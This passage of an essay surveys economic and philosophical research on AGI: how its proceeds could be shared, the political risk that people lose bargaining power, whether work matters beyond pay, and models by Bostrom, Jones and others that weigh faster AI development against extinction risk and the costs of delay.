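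If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, a tax of about 20 percent on that income would raise a fifth of output. A public fund could raise as much by owning a fifth of all capital, though its stake would shrink if it paid out all its income while other owners reinvested theirs. The fund would be cheapest to set up before investors expected AGI's profits and bid up share prices. If people owned shares directly instead, those short of money might sell them, so the government might have to forbid sales.

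In principle, sharing can leave nobody worse off. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. A tax on the winners can restore the losers' old pay and still leave the winners better off. The tax starts at zero and rises as AI improves. But AGI might raise few workers' wages, so the tax would have to fall on the owners of capital.

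The usual objection to a basic income is that people would work less. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more redistribution can lower or raise the number of people who work, depending on how the model describes their attitudes to labour. The number of people who work matters while the economy still needs them, but after AGI it would hardly affect output.

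### The case against waiting

Barnett and colleagues think full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They expect great abundance and medical cures that could dramatically extend the lives of billions of people alive today. RAND's break-even figures include the value of the output lost by forgoing agents, but not the value of the lives those cures could extend.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts those lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would extend this to 1,400 years. If building it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone,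 it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend a 97 percent gamble. That figure comes from a calculation that compares only building AGI now with never building it, and counts a person's thousandth extra year as much as the first. In his later models, AI becomes safer over time, future years count for less, and people may be averse to risk. The best choice in these models is usually to delay by a few years at most, unless the danger is very high and safety research progresses slowly. In many cases he would develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He argues that researchers learn most from studying the actual system, whereas Aguirre would stop before building it.

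People would also disagree about when to launch AGI, for good personal reasons. Someone who is 80, seriously ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objects that adding up years of life leaves out what people want for their children and the world. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse this perspective by itself, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. The omission is large, because many parents would refuse a treatment that gave them centuries of life but had a one in three chance of killing their children.

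### Would the payments last?

Brynjolfsson worried that people whose work nobody needs would have no way to defend their income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse". In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they argue that work is most people's main bargaining chip. Companies that don't need workers for their profits and governments that don't need workers' taxes would have less reason to invest in them. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this to what happens in states that live off oil or minerals, which often do little to raise ordinary citizens' living standards.

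*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to political rights. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave them reason to educate citizens and let them vote. If taxes on AI profits paid for the state and machines did its work, elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. People could receive a basic income for a long time under relative disempowerment, but having lost their influence, they could do little to prevent absolute disempowerment.

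Some evidence suggests that the proceeds of AGI could be shared widely. Norway shares wealth widely despite its oil, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries have secured reliable incomes by voting. But Norway still depends on its workers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 its governor roughly halved the payment to help balance the budget, even though the recipients could still work and vote.

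Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions after AGI as a tail risk, and thinks unprecedented abundance and freedom are also possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Voters might interrupt it once they noticed their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies growing rich from AI could use their money to shape policy and public opinion before then.

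Drago and Laine would rather spread ownership than rely on a basic income. They want ordinary people to train their own AI models, run them on affordable hardware and control their own data. This would give people something to bargain with, but a household's AI might earn little competing with a large data centre. Ownership also depends on courts and governments, which could take it away. The best time to secure it is therefore while employers and governments still need people.

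Forgoing AGI would preserve more of that bargaining power than any payment could. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability, so a ban on AGI might not stop it if less capable systems took over most of the work.

### Is work worth having for its own sake?

The best evidence that work matters beyond pay comes from an experiment that Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran in refugee camps in Bangladesh and published in 2022. They gave some refugees a paid job and others the same amount of money without one. The job improved well-being substantially more than the money alone, and 66 percent of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

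A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became happier when they reached retirement, though they were no more likely to be working than before. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what society expects. If nobody expected people to work, that part of the harm could disappear. People with money and freedom might also miss a job less than the refugees did, because the refugees had few other ways to fill their days.

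Neither study describes a society that needs no one's work. In such a society, people could still raise children, play sport or look after their neighbours, but some would miss being useful to strangers.

### Countries that do not own the AI

Divided equally, a fifth of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output would give each person about $2,500 a year, or $7,500 if output tripled. That would be a large gain for the poorest people, but their governments could not collect most of the money. A country with no AI companies could tax domestic sales of AI services, but its customers would bear part of the tax, and most of the profits would remain abroad.

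*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore argues that a world in which AI could do all work would need a globally administered basic income. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that AGI could produce "algorithmic colonialism" unless ownership and economic incentives change. Giving away a fifth of output would be a far larger commitment than foreign aid, and rich countries on average give less than half of their longstanding aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

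### Can the gains wait?

Aguirre argues that waiting has an "enormous asymmetric benefit", because nobody can undo a catastrophe that wipes out humanity. If AGI has benefits that tools cannot provide, humanity can build it once it is safe, and he thinks "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

But deaths during a delay are also irreversible. At the current rate, about 0.8 percent of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay, and about 15 percent during a 20-year delay. "Almost everyone" is reasonable for a short delay, or if it includes the many people not yet born, but it is much less convincing for today's adults if the delay lasts 50 years.

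Bostrom's model makes long waits look worse than they are because it uses an annual death rate of one in 40. At that rate, 39 percent of people would die during a 20-year wait. Even if the wait made AGI perfectly safe, waiting would raise people's average life expectancy only if building AGI now carried a risk above 38 percent. At the current death rate, the threshold would be about 14 percent. Population ageing would raise it somewhat, while better tools would lower it by saving some people during the wait. Slow clinical trials would also lower it, because even AGI built now could not save everyone who would die during those 20 years.

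The case for waiting also depends on the delay making AGI safer. If a ban ended most safety research, or if researchers could learn little without an AGI to study, people would die waiting for AGI and the danger would remain.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, later published in *AER: Insights*) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year. An annual extinction risk of 2 percent costs the equivalent of 12 percent of consumption (2 × 6), so the AI is not worth using at all. At a 1 percent risk, the cost starts at 6 percent, so the AI is worth using for a while.

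How long society should use the AI depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

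In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
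| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk.

This makes Aguirre's claims about medicine especially important. Jones compares an economy with AI to one without it, but the relevant alternative here is an economy with AI tools. Suppose γ is 2 and tools alone could halve the death rate. By Jones's formula, the largest risk worth taking for AGI's faster growth would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent. If tools achieved only half of that reduction in deaths, the limit would be about 18 percent.

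Jones says the annual risks in his first model are made up. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many would consider extinction far worse. He leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Jones (2025) examines safety spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer, and its corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

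Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a delay of up to a year. An AI company first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development path. Its computing power grows during the delay, so it can follow that path and still put more into safety. In one scenario, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were less than 57 percent as productive as in Gan's main scenario, no policy could meet both his limit on monthly risk and his deadline.

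### Slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. The disasters they consider include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation. Some industries can't go back to the old technology after a disaster, so adopting the new one slowly limits the damage.

In the paper's example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent, so wider adoption becomes safer. If the new technology brings growth of 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it brings growth of 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies more caution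 because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with the technology's long-run benefits.

These results favour gradual adoption rather than a permanent ban. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. But they assume society learns about the danger simply as time passes. If society has to use the technology to learn, as Gans argues, some early experiments would be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also excludes growth faster than the rate at which people discount the future (4 percent in their example), so it does not cover the booms some economists expect from AGI.

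### Separating job loss from catastrophe

| Reason to forgo AGI | Would lasting payments remove it? | Would making AGI safe remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their pay | Yes | No |
| People lose bargaining power | Not by themselves | No |
| People lose work they value | No | No |
| AGI kills or permanently overpowers humanity | No | Yes |

Jones and Bostrom do not model unemployment, so we can't use their results to decide whether to forgo AGI to protect jobs. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption could apply to either danger if the damage is large and hard to reverse.

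Aguirre's argument for waiting is stronger for preventing catastrophe than for protecting jobs. If researchers made AGI safe, the main reason to wait would be gone, but AGI could still replace workers as soon as it arrived. Waiting would help those workers only if society used the time to give them a secure share of the AI, or if they had retired by then.
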